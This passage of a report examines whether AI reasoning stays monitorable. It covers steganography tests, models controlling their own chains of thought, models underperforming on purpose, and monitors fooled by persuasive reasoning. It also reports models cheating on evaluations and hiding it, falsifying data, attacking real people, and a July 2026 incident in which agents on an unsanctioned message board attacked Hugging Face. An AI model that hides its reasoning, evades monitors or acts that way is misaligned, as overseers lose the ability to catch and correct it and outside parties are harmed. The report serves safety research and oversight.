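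This is good evidence that one model did not depend on hidden wording to solve one kind of problem. The test would have missed a signal in the choice of method or example, because rewording would not have removed it. It would also have missed a code that the model used only on rare occasions, such as when planning sabotage, because solving MATH problems would not have prompted its use.

### Hidden mathematics in a programming job

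OpenAI ran a more demanding test on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The model's safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes a programming task with a secret mathematics problem attached. Astra had to solve the problem and put the answer into its program without alerting a monitor. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it would need a chain of thought.

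The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, almost completely failed some of these problems, though it usually solved them when they were its only task. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw the whole record caught it every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra cannot do complex steganographic reasoning.

The monitor's task was easier than it would be in practice, because its instructions were to look for irrelevant mathematics. A company worried about sabotage would not know what subject to look for. OpenAI also relied on instructions, and training might bring out more. Still, the result agrees with the experiments by Schulz and colleagues.

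OpenAI observed steganographic messaging. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra both followed instructions to smuggle confidential figures out in a document. Sol hid the figures more subtly, so Astra was easier to catch from its actions alone. OpenAI does not regard this as a sign that Astra was less inclined to conceal what it was doing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. It ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected when told to do so. Anthropic calls this "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor. The company also monitored the model's use internally and found no long-running deception or evasion of oversight.

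Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of their system card, the new model has stronger covert abilities, but Anthropic does not think they overturn its argument that the risk is low. These findings do not show whether either model uses a code without being asked to, which the 2025 test examined.

According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Google describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", but also as harder to monitor than that of its earlier models.

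### Control over written reasoning

To mislead a monitor, a model would need some control over what it writes in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues measured this in March 2026 by giving models a problem and an instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. OpenAI's summary of the results, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, reports that 13 models followed the instruction in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but continued to break it.

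Larger models had somewhat more control, but all models had less when they reasoned for longer. In one small model, control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their control only slightly. The results were encouraging, but following an instruction about lowercase letters is only a stand-in for hiding a plan.

Six months later, the findings had changed. The table below compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tests by OpenAI and by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), both reported in Astra's system card.

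| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, OpenAI test | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, AISI test | 48% | 93% |
| Mathematics solved with no written reasoning, AISI test | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI's percentages cover only reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, so they are not directly comparable with AISI's. The older GPT-5.5 scored 1.7% in the same range. AISI found that control still fell sharply over longer stretches of reasoning.

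Astra's control also increased during reinforcement learning, whereas Chen and colleagues had seen it decrease in the small model. OpenAI is still investigating why, but is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly. It also found that control rose along with the ability to solve problems without writing anything.

One of OpenAI's examples suggests how the two abilities might be connected. The researchers asked Astra a factual question and told it to think about something else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. The description probably contained no hidden reasoning. Astra seems to have found the answer without needing the text, so it could write anything.

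### Hard problems with nothing written down

The last row of the table bears directly on the argument that models must reason visibly to solve hard tasks. AISI measured the difficulty of competition problems by how long people take to solve them, then found the difficulty at which a model that must answer immediately gets half the problems right. Measured in human solving time, this was more than eight times as long for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result.

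A company that asks its assistant for only a number and forbids a scratchpad can no longer assume that the assistant could not have reasoned about its choice. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers who rely on monitoring must show that their models could not cause a catastrophe without a chain of thought, which becomes harder as models can do more without one.

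Wang and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) and found that the ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Inc. Russia reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and that decisions about architecture, training methods and computing costs also played a part. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation.

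The same study's control scores may not predict how well a model can evade a monitor. In some of its tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading one.

AISI's own report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), describes the same trends across leading models. AISI found that these models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models were also more likely to get past a monitor with access only to their actions. AISI does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

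A change in architecture could speed up the trend. Press reports suggested that Astra passes its results through the same layers several times before it writes each token, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. In the earlier example, running a 100-step stack eight times would allow 800 steps in sequence, so a 1,000-step calculation would need as few as two tokens instead of ten.

OpenAI is quite confident that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, Mowshowitz suspects that the loss of monitorability is related to the new technique. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the reports by warning of "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", according to TNW (2026).

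*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines the openly available Ouro looped models. When the number of passes rose from four to eight, the written reasoning stayed about the same length on most tasks. Changes in how much a monitor could learn from the reasoning did not correlate significantly with changes in its length. A company therefore can't judge how looping affects monitoring just by checking that its model still writes as much as before.

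### What a model leaves out

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the proportion of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the training by the reasoning alone would have overestimated its success. Google cites the accident to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

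As in the 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, the model may not have used a code, because it could have stopped writing about the shortcut instead.

Suppose the assistant recommends experiment 5 because it is the least likely to expose a flaw, and writes a memo about costs and sample sizes. If the assistant is using steganography, the memo's wording also encodes the real reason, and somebody with the right knowledge can recover it. If the assistant leaves the reason out, nobody can recover it from the memo. Paraphrasing the memo might destroy a hidden message, but neither paraphrasing nor the steganographic gap would reveal a reason that was left out.

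*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes separate scores for legibility (how easily a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning the text includes). A code lowers legibility or makes the text look more complete than it is. Omitting reasoning lowers coverage, even if the remaining text is clear.

A model that passes the paraphrase test may still give incomplete reasoning. An early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the test, but Anthropic found in a separate study that the model often failed to mention hints that had changed its answers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the model mentioned such hints 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1.

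Counting how often models mention a hint can exaggerate how unfaithful their explanations are. Exame describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showing that a hint can shape a model's written reasoning steps even when the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test were faithful by other measures.

Models also omit information when they break rules. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each and found that all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The models often didn't mention the cheating in their chains of thought, and when asked about it afterwards, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but a monitor would have had the same difficulty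 finding evidence of cheating if they had been.

OpenAI traces most of Astra's lower monitorability to omission as well. In tests where nobody asked it to hide anything, Astra wrote shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes almost none, so the monitor often lacked the evidence it needed. Most of the difference in monitorability disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length. It remained in two sets of tests, where a change OpenAI made to the test altered Astra's answers, but the reasons Astra gave seemed unrelated to the change.

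### Reasoning that persuades the monitor

Even full and readable reasoning can mislead. AISI studied an incident in which agents running Claude Mythos 5 attacked targets outside a test by submitting malicious code and using fake accounts to press a person to approve it. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that when researchers recreated the situation and gave the model evidence that its target was a real person, the attack rate did not fall. The model would agree that the attack would do harm and carry it out anyway, or wrongly conclude that the target was simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one, which suggests that it was reasoning towards a conclusion that would justify the attack.

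A monitor that reads such reasoning may accept the excuse. Exame reports that AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full chain of thought. OpenAI does not give the number of records or explain the difference in its report of the test. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

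In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors. *Monitoring Monitorability* concludes that monitors that can read the chain of thought outperform those that see only actions in practical settings, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its own company's software in a simulation, a sensitive monitor that saw the full record caught almost every attempt, while one that saw only the reasoning did much worse. A company should therefore give the monitor both the reasoning and the actions, and also run a second check on the actions alone, so that a persuasive explanation can't keep every monitor from raising an alarm.

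Some misconduct leaves little for a monitor to detect. On OpenAI's instructions, Astra deliberately did badly in tests of its abilities. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor checking its reasoning for this behaviour caught it less than 11% of the time on one set of questions, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring had access to the full record and still caught almost nothing on those questions. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret. An assistant that steers a company away from informative experiments would be just as hard to catch.

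### Behaviour with and without instructions

Most of these evasion results come from models that OpenAI told to misbehave, so they show what the models can do, not what they are likely to do. One test falls between the two because OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system but did not ask for the concealment that followed. At first, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. After OpenAI added a notice that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and none at all in some attacks, and the monitor caught far fewer of them. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack.

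The effect was inconsistent. In the multiple-choice test of deliberate underperformance, Astra concealed its reasoning only when OpenAI told it to avoid detection, not when OpenAI merely mentioned the monitor.

Reported rates of unprompted misconduct are mostly low. AISI found no sabotage in its unprompted tests of Astra as a safety research assistant. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored inside the company, apparently to finish users' tasks rather than pursue its own goals.

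A low rate of misconduct in tests is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. In Apollo's tests, Astra voiced this suspicion in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore does not treat Astra's low rate of misconduct as substantial evidence about its goals. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced the suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model.

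Records of ordinary use suffer less from this problem. Exame cites an OpenAI study of six models. Depending on the model, suspicion appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Monitoring real work is therefore particularly valuable, although it can only count the misconduct it detects.

### The message board

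The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is the clearest known case of agents opening a covert channel without being asked. According to METR, roughly 1,200 agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

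The agents' writing was apparently readable, since METR could reconstruct from the transcripts what they had done and what they were after.

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first warning of the attack, which OpenAI had not discovered. *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, an opinion piece (Galetti, 2026), says that Hugging Face announced that unknown attackers had broken in, and that OpenAI later had to admit that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had noticed the break-in but not the messages.

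According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. A long, readable record was accumulating the whole time, but nothing was checking it for misconduct.

OpenAI has since required monitoring of all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. A team is expected to pause the work if it cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used by the monitored work.

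Outside monitors often see less than the developer does. When AISI tested Astra, OpenAI's public interface was supposed to provide summaries of the model's reasoning, but up to 80% of them were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, though it was compressed and contained more unclear phrases than the reasoning of earlier models. Preliminary evidence suggested that the reasoning might become less readable late in long tasks. If this is confirmed, monitors will have the most trouble with the longest runs, where an agent has had the most time to go wrong.

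### Channels outside the transcript

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists communication between agents as one of four places where overseers can look for problems, along with internal activity, chains of thought and external actions. Overseers can monitor that communication only if they know where it takes place. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents could communicate through shared hardware when asked to, outside any transcript.

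The agents showed this ability on request, whereas agents used the message board without permission. A monitor that reads transcripts would miss such messages, and a paraphraser or replay server would have no text to work on. The problem resembles Lampson's example of signalling through a shared machine's load. A company can close such a channel only by separating the agents' machines or limiting what each agent can detect of the others' activity.
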